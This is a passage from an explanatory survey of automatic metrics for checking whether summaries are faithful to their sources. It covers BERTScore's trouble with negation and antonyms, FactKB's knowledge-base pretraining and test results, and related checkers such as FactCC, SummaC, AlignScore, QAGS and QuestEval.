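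Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The task was to score true paraphrases above false ones. BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.685, while BLEU was close to chance at 0.527. The vectors carry some information about who did what to whom, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.685 would still make many mistakes.

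### Why opposites have similar vectors

A model that learns by guessing hidden words gives similar vectors to words that fit the same gaps. This follows from the "distributional hypothesis", the idea that a word's surroundings indicate its meaning. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, blame this hypothesis for the poor handling of negation and antonyms. The words "approved" and "rejected", for example, both fit in "The council ___ the plan". Weekdays, footballers' names and percentages are similarly interchangeable. The context shows that the missing word is a verdict, a weekday or a name, but often gives little help in determining which one.

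In the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors", and the paper includes examples from 560 translations ranked from best to worst. One translation has "English" where the reference mentions a lack of knowledge of "the German language". Human raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation replaced Monday with Tuesday. Human raters ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore can also miss an equivalence that requires arithmetic. It ranked a translation with "1,80 metres" for "5ft 11in" 551st, while human raters ranked it 124th.

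Negation is another problem, because adding "not" leaves the other words in the sentence unchanged. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT uses negation. Given sentences like "A robin is a ___", BERT always rated the true completion, such as "bird", as more probable than a false one. It still did so when the sentence became "A robin is not a ___", although that completion was now false. If "not" barely affects BERT's predictions, it probably doesn't change the vectors of the surrounding words much either.

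### Tests with controlled changes of meaning

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested whether the metric scores good translations above bad ones. Its first dataset consists of German sentences, each with two correct English translations and one or two faulty ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and BERTScore passed if it scored the other correct one above every faulty one. It passed 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore did best on errors that produced an obviously wrong word and worst on errors in punctuation and small function words, where it passed about 40% of the time.

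In Hanna and Bojar's second dataset, each faulty machine translation came with a corrected version, which kept most of its wording, and an independent human translation. When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore chose the corrected version over the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. Hanna and Bojar then used the corrected version as the reference, so that the faulty translation shared most of the reference's wording and the correct alternative, the independent translation, did not. BERTScore's accuracy fell to between 44% and 50%, no better than chance, for six of the seven error types, and to 73% for untranslated words. BLEU stayed below 13% for all seven. This second setting closely resembles the choice between A and B.

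*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026), which proposes a metric for summaries of product reviews, compares a few sentences with "The car is fast".

| Sentence | Same claim? | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car is slow | No | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| The car is quick | Yes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The car is not fast | No | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The car is not slow | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| The car is sluggish | No | 0.75 | 0.76 |
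| The car is pretty fast around the corners | Yes | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The car is pretty slow around the corners | No | 0.50 | 0.71 |

This is a toy example with one reference, but it shows unusually clearly that close vectors don't always mean the same thing. "Slow" and "sluggish" make nearly the same false claim, yet their scores differ by 0.18, probably because "slow" is the usual opposite of "fast" and "sluggish" is a rarer word. The sentence's length also affects the score more than its truth does. Adding "pretty" and "around the corners" to the true claim lowers the score by 0.28, while then replacing "fast" with "slow" lowers it by only 0.01 more.

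Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*. They needed a metric for user stories, which are one-sentence statements of what someone wants a program to do. They wrote 60 pairs of stories, of which 40 had the same meaning, 20 with small changes of wording and 20 with about half the words changed. The other 20 pairs had different meanings, such as "encrypted storage for document security" and "compression for storage reduction".

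| Metric | Small rewording | Heavy rewording | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

Ouf and colleagues conclude that the two larger models distinguish meanings poorly, because scores of 81 and 84 look high for texts with different meanings. That seems too harsh on RoBERTa-large. If these are raw scores, as they appear to be, unrelated sentences also score about 81 with that model. The 15-point gap between heavy rewording and different meaning is also wider than BLEU's 9 or ROUGE-L's 5, so the test is mainly evidence that BERTScore handles paraphrase better than word counting.

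The test provides little evidence about subtle falsehoods, because none of the categories isolates a small edit that reverses the meaning. Ouf and colleagues then adopted BERT-base and treated scores of 0.9 or more as "faithful generation". Anghinoni and Sanchez used the same model for their car sentences, and "The car is slow" scored high enough against "The car is fast" to count as faithful under that rule.

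BERTScore has milder trouble with numbers. *FinNuE* (2025) altered the figures in financial sentences and checked whether BERTScore rated the numerically closest variant above the most distant one. BERTScore did so in 92% of the simplest cases, so it does respond to numerical differences, but it was much less reliable at ranking several variants. Replacing BERT with FinBERT, a version trained further on financial documents, made no difference.

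### Stronger encoders and negation-aware training

Most recent work on the problem concerns sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. They differ from BERTScore but come from similar models and share its weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine recent embedding models rated the negation closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated the two equally close.

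That example is worse than average. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent, the paraphrase came out closer than the negation 77% of the time. *Sentence Smith* (2025) likewise found that embedding models made errors in 29% of cases with negated sentences, compared with about 9% when a word had been replaced by a more general one. In a small audit that held word overlap equal, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that the two best of nine encoder set-ups usually separated reversals from paraphrases, but that switching to a stronger encoder did not make a checker with a fixed threshold work.

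Training on negations helps more. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained the embedding model MPNet to move each sentence away from its negations and towards its hedged versions. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" dropped from 0.81 to 0.39. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, while the average on 56 general tasks fell from 58.8 to 57.1. Most of that drop came from tasks such as document search, where the score fell from 43 to 36. A search engine should treat "is safe" and "is not safe" as close, because both are about safety, so one set of vectors cannot serve search and negation detection equally well. Cao instead leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the vector positions that respond to negation, but only for tasks that need it.

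Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, had applied the same idea to metrics. They trained MPNet and a small version of BLEURT (a metric that learns from human ratings) on sentences paired with negations and paraphrases. They then measured how far each score fell when a translation contained one planted error.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
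| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Replaced number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Both retrained metrics react strongly to negation and noticeably more to antonyms. Relative to its score range, NegBLEURT is no better than BLEURT-20 on names and numbers. It appears to have improved because its scores cover about twice the range of BLEURT-20's, as the last row shows. NegMPNet is less sensitive to a replaced name than the model it started from. The training pairs taught these models about negation, and improving them on names and numbers would presumably require training pairs that cover those errors.

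## FactKB: a model trained on facts, then taught to compare summary and source

Feng and colleagues introduced FactKB in 2023 to assess whether a news article supports a summary of it. The metric mainly targets errors in names and relations, where negation training brought little improvement. FactKB runs the summary and the article through a language model together and produces a single prediction, whereas BERTScore processes its two texts separately.

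Two of FactKB's four creators, Vidhisha Balachandran and Yulia Tsvetkov, had earlier helped build FRANK, the benchmark of labelled summaries. They designed FactKB in response to the kinds of errors that FRANK had revealed.

### The errors that earlier checkers missed

Pagnoni and colleagues asked FRANK's annotators to sort each error into one of seven types. The table below applies these types to the hotel article. Its last column shows how often each type occurred in the output of BertS2S, the most accurate of the four systems Pagnoni and colleagues tested on the BBC articles in XSum.

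| Error type | Example for the hotel article | Share of BertS2S's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation | Councillors rejected a four-star hotel | 10% |
| Entity | Residents voted to approve a four-star hotel | 25% |
| Circumstance | Councillors approved the hotel on Friday | 23% |
| Coreference | They approved the hotel (when the summary has not said who "they" are) | 0% |
| Discourse link | Councillors approved the hotel after builders had knocked down three others | 0% |
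| Out of article | Councillors approved a hotel in Bournemouth | 38% |
| Grammatical | Hotel approve have the four-star voted | 3% |

Relation, entity and circumstance errors are together called semantic frame errors. A semantic frame describes an event by what happened, who took part, and details such as the time and place. These errors made up 52% to 58% of each system's errors on XSum, and Feng and colleagues cite this majority as the reason for building FactKB. The largest single type, however, was out-of-article content, at 34% to 45%.

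Coreference and discourse link errors barely occur in XSum because its summaries are one sentence long. FRANK also covers CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries average three sentences and copy much more of the article's wording. Entity and coreference errors are the most common in that dataset. At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

The source-based scorers available in 2021 tracked these errors poorly. The table gives the partial Pearson correlations that Pagnoni and colleagues found between four of them and the human judgments.

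| Scorer | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC, trained on artificially altered sentences | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| DAE, which checks grammatical links between words | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| QAGS, which compares answers to generated questions | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| FEQA, another question-based method | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

FactCC detected semantic frame errors better than any other metric in the study, but its scores were almost unrelated to discourse errors, which DAE detected best. On CNN/Daily Mail, both scorers worked better on summaries from older systems than on summaries from systems built from pretrained language models. This is probably because the artificial errors used to train the scorers resemble the older systems' mistakes.

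Feng and colleagues blame the training data too. Most checkers had learned from artificial errors inserted into a fairly small set of documents, while the people, organisations and events in the news keep changing. They therefore trained a model on a large number of facts before teaching it to check summaries.

### Triples and masked-word training

A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as triples. Each triple consists of two entities and the relation between them, such as (East Cliff, located in, Bournemouth). Together, the triples form a network, with entities as points and relations as links. For their main experiments, Feng and colleagues used YAGO, an encyclopedic knowledge base built on Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia.

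They started from RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the RoBERTa-large model often used for BERTScore. Like BERT, RoBERTa had already learned to predict hidden words in ordinary text. This masked-word training adjusts the model to reduce the loss,

loss = −log p(hidden word, given the visible words)

averaged over all the gaps. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it is only 0.7.

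Factuality pretraining continues this process with text generated from the knowledge base. Feng and colleagues devised three ways to generate it, which they call entity wiki, evidence extraction and knowledge walk.

### Three ways to turn facts into training text

Entity wiki gathers the facts that link one entity directly to others. It writes each fact as a crude sentence and puts a separator after it:

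text = entity + relation 1 + neighbour 1 + separator + entity + relation 2 + neighbour 2 + separator + …

The program then hides entities and relations at random, with a probability of 15%. Feng and colleagues give an example with three statements about the astronomer Johannes Kepler. One is "Johannes Kepler is an ___", and another, that he wrote *Astronomia nova*, helps to fill the gap. The third wrongly gives his birthplace as Italy, when he was born in what is now Germany. If a knowledge base contained that error, the model would learn it along with the true facts.

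Evidence extraction combines one incomplete fact with a paragraph about its subject:

text = entity + relation + ___ + first paragraph of the entity's Wikipedia article

For example, "Hillary Clinton party affiliation ___" comes before a paragraph that describes Clinton as a member of the Democratic Party. This exercise is the closest of the three to checking a summary, because the model can find the answer in the text. But the program picks facts at random, and the opening paragraph doesn't always include the answer, in which case the model can only rely on what it has already learned.

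Knowledge walk starts at a random entity, follows a random link to another entity, and continues until it has taken five steps:

text = entity 0 + relation 1 + entity 1 + relation 2 + entity 2 + … + relation 5 + entity 5

The program again hides some of the entities and relations. A shortened example reads "University of Edinburgh located in Scotland located in ___ is a continent", where the missing word is "Europe". The aim is to prepare the model for claims that combine several facts. Feng and colleagues used a random sample of 100,000 walks because the number of possible walks is enormous. For example, a knowledge base with 10,000 entities and ten links each would have 10,000 × 10⁵, or a billion, walks of five steps.

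| Strategy | Number of texts | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity wiki | One per entity | 5.4 million |
| Evidence extraction | 100,000 | 12.2 million |
| Knowledge walk | 100,000 | 2.7 million |

A knowledge-walk text averages 27 tokens, while a text with a Wikipedia paragraph averages 122. Feng and colleagues produced three versions of FactKB by training a separate model on each strategy's texts, with five passes through the texts. This stage took about an hour and a half on their computing cluster.

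### Fine-tuning on labelled summaries

So far the model has been trained to fill gaps in facts, but not on summaries labelled as true or false. It learns to judge summaries in a second stage, fine-tuning, on human-labelled examples from the FactCollect dataset. Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FactGraph*, compiled this dataset from four earlier collections, including FRANK and the XSum labels of Maynez and colleagues. After removing duplicates, they had 9,567 pairs of a summary sentence and its article, split about equally between "factual" and "non-factual". They used 8,667 pairs for training, 300 for tuning and 600 for testing.

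FactKB's input is the summary, a separator and the article, joined into one sequence. Within RoBERTa, each token's vector can draw on every other token in the sequence. The vector for "rejected" in a summary can therefore reflect the fact that the article reports a vote in favour. A special token at the start of the sequence has a vector of its own, and a small classifier turns this vector into two numbers, f for "factual" and n for "non-factual". The score is

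score = e^f / (e^f + e^n)

which always lies between 0 and 1. If f and n are equal, the score is 0.5. If n is larger than f by 5.4, the score is about 0.0045.

FactKB uses a knowledge base, YAGO, only during pretraining, not when it scores a summary. It can't look up whether East Cliff is in Bournemouth, and correcting an entry in YAGO wouldn't change its scores until someone trained the model again.

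FactKB is simple to use because the user only has to supply a summary and its source and run one model. Ribeiro and colleagues' scorer, FactGraph, first has to convert the sentences into graphs of their meaning, and QAGS has to generate and answer questions.

### Using the score to measure semantic distortion

A low score suggests that the summary has changed the article's meaning or added to it, so 1 − score can serve as a measure of semantic distortion. However, this measure mainly reflects the model's confidence in its verdict and is a poor guide to how serious the distortion is. Feng and colleagues published scores for ten false summaries, all between 0.0035 and 0.0063.

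One of the ten is a garbled summary of a BBC article about the real East Cliff scheme, on which the hotel example is based. It says the approved plans were to build "more than 1,000 old buildings", and it scored 0.0037, meaning "almost certainly non-factual". Another summary is much closer to the truth, but its score of 0.0063 also means only "almost certainly non-factual". Its article says that the number of plastic bags in use in England had risen by 200 million, while the summary says that a record number of people were using them.

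If the design works as intended, FactKB should give low scores to candidates A and C and a high score to candidate B, the fair paraphrase. FactKB never receives the reference, so B's lack of shared words with it doesn't matter. Candidate C is the hardest case because "in bournemouth" is true and FactKB may have learned that fact in training. However, FactCollect includes labels from FRANK, whose annotators marked out-of-article content as an error.

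### Results on FactCollect

Feng and colleagues first tested FactKB on the 600 FactCollect pairs that Ribeiro and colleagues had set aside. The strongest competing metrics were FactGraph and a sentence-by-sentence checker from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues' *SummaC* (2021). The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model | All pairs | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-base without factuality pretraining | 76.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
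| SummaC | 86.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| FactGraph, best version | 87.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| FactKB, entity wiki | 89.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FactKB, evidence extraction | 89.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| FactKB, knowledge walk | 89.1 | 78.3 | 76.4 |

All three versions of FactKB beat every other metric tested, by the widest margin on XSum. The three versions performed about equally well, so the test gives no reason to prefer one strategy over another.

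The overall figure of 89% is much higher than the roughly 77% on each dataset separately, even though both results come from the same pairs. The other models show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a likely cause is that most CNN/Daily Mail summaries are factual and most XSum summaries are not. Laban and colleagues report that 85% of summaries are factual in one of the CNN/Daily Mail collections behind FactCollect, compared with about 10% in the XSum collection labeled by Maynez and colleagues.

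Suppose a checker could only tell which dataset a summary came from, and labelled every CNN/Daily Mail summary factual and every XSum summary non-factual. Given 100 summaries from each dataset, it would correctly label 85 of the 95 factual summaries and 90 of the 105 non-factual ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 88% overall but 50% on each dataset, the same as guessing. The datasets are easy to tell apart because CNN/Daily Mail summaries copy much more from their articles.

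FactKB's other results support this explanation. Feng and colleagues also report a "micro" F1, which equals plain accuracy when every item has exactly one label. On XSum, the entity wiki version had an accuracy of 91.8% and a balanced accuracy of 77.3%. A gap that large is possible only if the rarer label covers less than a fifth of the pairs. The figures for the separate datasets are therefore a better guide to how well FactKB distinguishes true from false summaries of the same kind.

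Factuality pretraining raised balanced accuracy by about 13 points overall and by about 15 on each dataset. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues tested FactGraph without its graphs, which made it a text-only model similar in size to RoBERTa-base. It scored 88.4% on the 300 tuning pairs. Those pairs seem easier than the test pairs, since the full FactGraph scored 91.2% on them. Even so, a text-only model without knowledge-base training seems able to do much better than the baseline's 76.1%.

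The choice of knowledge base made little difference. Feng and colleagues repeated the knowledge-walk training with six of them. With RoBERTa, overall balanced accuracy was 89.1% for YAGO, 88.4% for UMLS, which covers medicine, and 87.4% for ConceptNet, which covers everyday common sense. Medical facts contain little about politicians or football clubs, so the benefit probably comes more from practice in connecting names and relations within a text than from the particular facts.

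### Results on FRANK

For the FRANK test, Feng and colleagues retrained FactKB without FRANK's own summaries. Their public code includes a copy of FactCollect filtered for this purpose. The table gives partial correlations with the human judgments.

| Scorer | Pearson, all | Spearman, all | Pearson, XSum | Spearman, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAGS | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa-base without factuality pretraining | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
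| FactGraph | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| FactKB, entity wiki | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| FactKB, knowledge walk | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

FactKB has a clear lead overall, except on XSum, where FactGraph ranks summaries better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.39 for the best version of FactKB. FactKB's Pearson correlation of 0.47 is high for this benchmark, but its scores explain only about 22% of the variation in the human scores (0.47 squared) after controlling for system and dataset.

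RoBERTa without factuality pretraining matched FactGraph's Pearson correlation and nearly matched its Spearman correlation, so it was not a weak baseline here. Pretraining still raised RoBERTa's correlations by 0.12 and 0.11, which is better evidence for factuality pretraining than the 13-point gain on FactCollect.

Small differences between published correlations should be interpreted with caution. Pagnoni and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.06 for QAGS on FRANK, while Feng and colleagues list 0.22, the value Ribeiro and colleagues had reported for the test portion. The choice of summaries and the way each team ran QAGS could both have contributed to the gap.

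The XSum part of the test was also less independent of the training data than it seems. FRANK took its XSum summaries from the system outputs of Maynez and colleagues, whose own labelled summaries remained in the training data. FactKB had therefore been trained on labelled summaries from the same systems.

### Results on scientific claims

Feng and colleagues wanted FactKB to work on subjects it had not seen in training, so they tested the model fine-tuned on news, without further training, on three datasets of scientific and medical claims. CovidFact contains claims from a Reddit forum about COVID-19, paired with research papers and web search results. HealthVer pairs health claims with COVID-19 research. SciFact takes its claims from sentences that cite biomedical papers and pairs them with the papers' abstracts. The table again gives balanced accuracy in percent.

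| Dataset | RoBERTa-base without factuality pretraining | Best rival checker | FactKB, range of three versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CovidFact | 59.0 | 57.6 | 63.7–64.8 |
| HealthVer | 55.0 | 57.3 | 58.5–60.1 |
| SciFact | 58.1 | 61.0 | 61.4–63.1 |

FactKB beat the other checkers on all three datasets, but even its best result has an average error rate of 35% across true and false claims, compared with 50% for chance. That error rate is too high for checking medical text without human review. Its lead on SciFact is only two percentage points, or about four of the 209 claims in the test set.

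The claims in these datasets did not come from summarization systems, so the tests concern fact-checking more than machine hallucination. Feng and colleagues also removed all the claims labelled "not enough information" from HealthVer and SciFact, because FactKB can only output "factual" or "non-factual". The tests on those two datasets therefore leave out additions like the one in candidate C, which the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

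### Which errors FactKB detects

To find out which errors explained FactKB's lead on FRANK, Feng and colleagues used a method from the original benchmark, leaving out one group of errors at a time and recomputing the correlation. If a scorer's correlation falls sharply without semantic frame errors, it must have been good at detecting them. FactKB showed a much larger effect than earlier scorers for semantic frame errors, which its pretraining was meant to address. It was equal or slightly better on discourse errors and on the remaining group, out-of-article and grammatical errors.

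Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an article about a girl who died after an elephant at Rabat Zoo in Morocco threw a stone. The machine-written summary says an elephant was "hit by a stone at a zoo in western france" after a tree had hit it. Human annotators scored the summary 0.

| Scorer | Score for the elephant summary |
| --- | --- |
| FactCC | 1.0000 |
| DAE | 0.9296 |
| QAGS | 0.5333 |
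| FactKB | 0.0043 |

FactKB clearly gives the best answer, but the example doesn't show why. Feng and colleagues present the example as a mistake about who was hit, but the summary also includes an invented tree and wrongly places the zoo in France. Any of these errors could have produced the low score. A cleaner test would use a summary whose only error is the victim.

Another of the ten published example summaries is closer to candidate A. It says Oxford's city council had approved a new burial site, while the article says the council had looked for one and found none suitable. FactCC scored the summary 1.0000, DAE 0.9990 and FactKB 0.0058.

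All ten examples are false summaries that Feng and colleagues chose because FactKB scored them correctly. A scorer that returned 0.004 for every text would do just as well on them. Only the larger tests, which include faithful summaries, can show that FactKB distinguishes them from false ones.

### Practical limits

FactKB gives one score for a whole text and does not show where the error is. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, since some less accurate checkers can locate the incorrect words. A user can narrow the search by scoring each sentence separately, which also matches the single-sentence examples in FactCollect. But a low score for candidate A would still not show that "rejected" is the error.

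FactKB also works only in English because it is built on RoBERTa-base, an English model. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation* (2025) tried it on text written from tables, so it had to leave out the other languages.

The model also has a short input window. RoBERTa-base can process 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words, and the summary and the article have to share that space. The example code from Feng and colleagues cuts off whatever does not fit, which is normally the end of the article, since the article is the longer text. Laban and colleagues counted an average of 33 sentences per article in one set of CNN/Daily Mail articles, so FactKB probably processes only about the first half of a typical article.

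A faithful summary may get a low score if its only support is in the missing part. This is less of a problem for news, because reporters usually put the main points first. It would be worse for a court judgment or a scientific paper, where the conclusion often comes at the end. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) points out that most work in this field covers short texts, and that summaries of long documents are much harder to check because they draw on thousands of tokens.

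More factuality pretraining does not always improve the results. Feng and colleagues got good results with 10,000 to 100,000 generated texts and one to ten passes through them, but larger amounts could make the model worse. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. For knowledge walks, five steps worked best. Combining all three strategies did not significantly improve performance. The combined model's balanced accuracy was 89.0% on FactCollect and 74.2% on XSum, where every single-strategy version scored higher.

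FactCollect is also dated, with summaries from systems built by about 2020. Many of those systems made crude mistakes, such as the tree in the elephant story, so good results on their summaries don't guarantee that FactKB will catch the subtler errors of current language models.

### Could stored facts outweigh the source?

FactKB's two training aims can conflict. Pretraining rewards the model for recalling facts about the world, but a summary should score highly whenever it agrees with its article, even if the article is wrong. The conflict matters most for fiction, outdated reports, and articles with mistakes. It also matters when a summary adds a true detail that isn't in the article, such as "in bournemouth", which the model might accept because it matches what the model has learned.

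Fine-tuning should counteract this, because the labels in FactCollect depend on the article. But the training data may contain few examples where checking a claim against the article and checking it against world knowledge give different labels. News reports are mostly true, and most of the unsupported additions that Maynez and colleagues found in XSum summaries were false, so a model that judged claims by their truth would usually give the right label. Such examples would be more common with the newer summarizer that Cao and colleagues tested, because its additions were true more often.

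If medical facts help FactKB check news almost as well as encyclopedic facts do, as the experiments with different knowledge bases suggest, then FactKB probably does not rely heavily on memorized facts about particular people and places. This evidence is indirect, though, because RoBERTa had already learned many facts from ordinary text before Feng and colleagues trained it further.

Tests of other models show that the risk is real. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced pairs of nearly identical passages, only one of which supports a given claim. Many of the pairs come from Wikipedia edits. In one, global sales of the Prius change from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so only the second passage supports the claim that Toyota has sold more than five million. A model trained on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset,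 changed its verdict in only 56% of such pairs. Adding the new pairs to its training raised the figure to 86%. Some of the failures may have come from overlooking a small edit rather than from relying on stored knowledge, but in either case the model gave too little weight to the evidence.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) isolated the effect of memory more directly. It tested whether language models could tell if one statement follows from another, then replaced the first statement with a random one so that the second no longer followed. The models were still more likely to classify the second statement as following when they identified it as something stated in their training text.

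In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran the test closest to summary checking. They had GPT-4o-mini score claims from Wikipedia against ordinary articles and against articles altered to support false versions of those claims. The model scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with ordinary articles, and in about 3% with altered articles, where the supported claim was false and the unsupported one was true. The average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also shrank with the altered articles. The model's stored knowledge therefore affected its scores but rarely reversed the ranking.

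None of these tests included FactKB, and there appears to be no published test of whether its stored facts affect its scores. A fairly simple one could pair Candidate C with a version that ends "in blackpool" instead of "in bournemouth". The article supports neither place name, so a scorer that relied only on the source should score the two sentences alike. If the true additions consistently scored higher across many such pairs, the difference would measure the influence of stored knowledge. A second test could change the article to place East Cliff in Blackpool, then check whether FactKB gives the higher score to the false sentence, which would now be faithful to the article.

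## Other ways to check a text against its source

Like FactKB, other source-based scorers take the candidate text and its source as input, but they are trained on different data and divide the texts differently. Some also locate the error or explain the score, which FactKB cannot do.

### FactCC: training on errors made by rules

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated training examples automatically to avoid the cost of human labels. Their program took sentences from CNN/Daily Mail articles and altered them. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a paraphrase, labeled "consistent". Adding or removing a "not", or swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, gave a sentence labeled "inconsistent". In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The program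 produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. The team fine-tuned BERT on them to create FactCC, which takes an article and one sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent.

On 503 examples from real summarizers, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. BERT trained on general entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. But FactCC can only learn the kinds of error that its rules produce. The negation rule applies only to auxiliary verbs such as "was" and "will", and no rule replaces a verb with its opposite, so the training data has no close match for candidate A's "rejected". Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors in the summaries, which people notice easily but are hard to write as rules.

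The program records where it makes each change, so the same data can train a model to locate errors. A second version, FactCCX, highlights the suspect words in the sentence and the relevant passage in the article. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 73%, but the highlights reduced the average time people took to check an example from 225 seconds to 178.

### SummaC and AlignScore: entailment in small pieces

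One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Most training data for these models consists of pairs of single sentences, and the models can fail on longer texts. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

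SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. For the same example, it produces this matrix of support probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
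| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column and averages these values, which gives 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

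Checking a summary against one article sentence at a time can fail when the summary combines several. Neither sentence of the hotel article alone supports all of Candidate B, so SummaC could give this faithful paraphrase a low score. Checking it against both sentences as a single block would solve the problem here. In tests by Laban and colleagues, two-sentence blocks had an overall balanced accuracy of 74.7%, about the same as the 74.4% for single sentences.

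*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used larger blocks and far more varied training data. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source into blocks of about 350 tokens and the candidate into sentences. It scores each sentence against every block, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. It uses a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification. Its developers converted every example into a context, a claim and a label for how well the two agree. For instance, a question and its answer can become a claim about the passage that contains the answer.

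### QAGS and QuestEval: comparing answers

A person might check a summary by asking what it says happened, then looking up the same point in the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, automated this in a metric called QAGS:

1. Pick names and noun phrases from the summary and generate questions to which they are the answers.
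2. Have a question-answering model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
3. Compare the two answers by their shared words, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for no overlap, and average over the questions.

Their example is a summary of a rugby match report.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
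| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

On these three questions, the score would be 0.33. QAGS normally uses 20 questions. A user can read the mismatched answers to see what went wrong. The method is less suited to catching a wrong verb, because the answers are always names or noun phrases. For candidate A, QAGS might generate "Who rejected a new hotel?", and an answering model that overlooks the verb could answer "councillors" for both texts, which would count as agreement.

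In the original tests, the Pearson correlation between QAGS and human judgments was 0.545 on 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries but only 0.175 on 239 XSum summaries. The XSum correlation was low even though Wang and colleagues had restored each article's missing first sentence so that facts such as first names would be available.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from the article as well as from the summary. The summary questions measure precision, as in QAGS, and the article questions measure recall. Recall here is the share of important questions that can be answered from the summary, with weights that reflect what human summaries usually include. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

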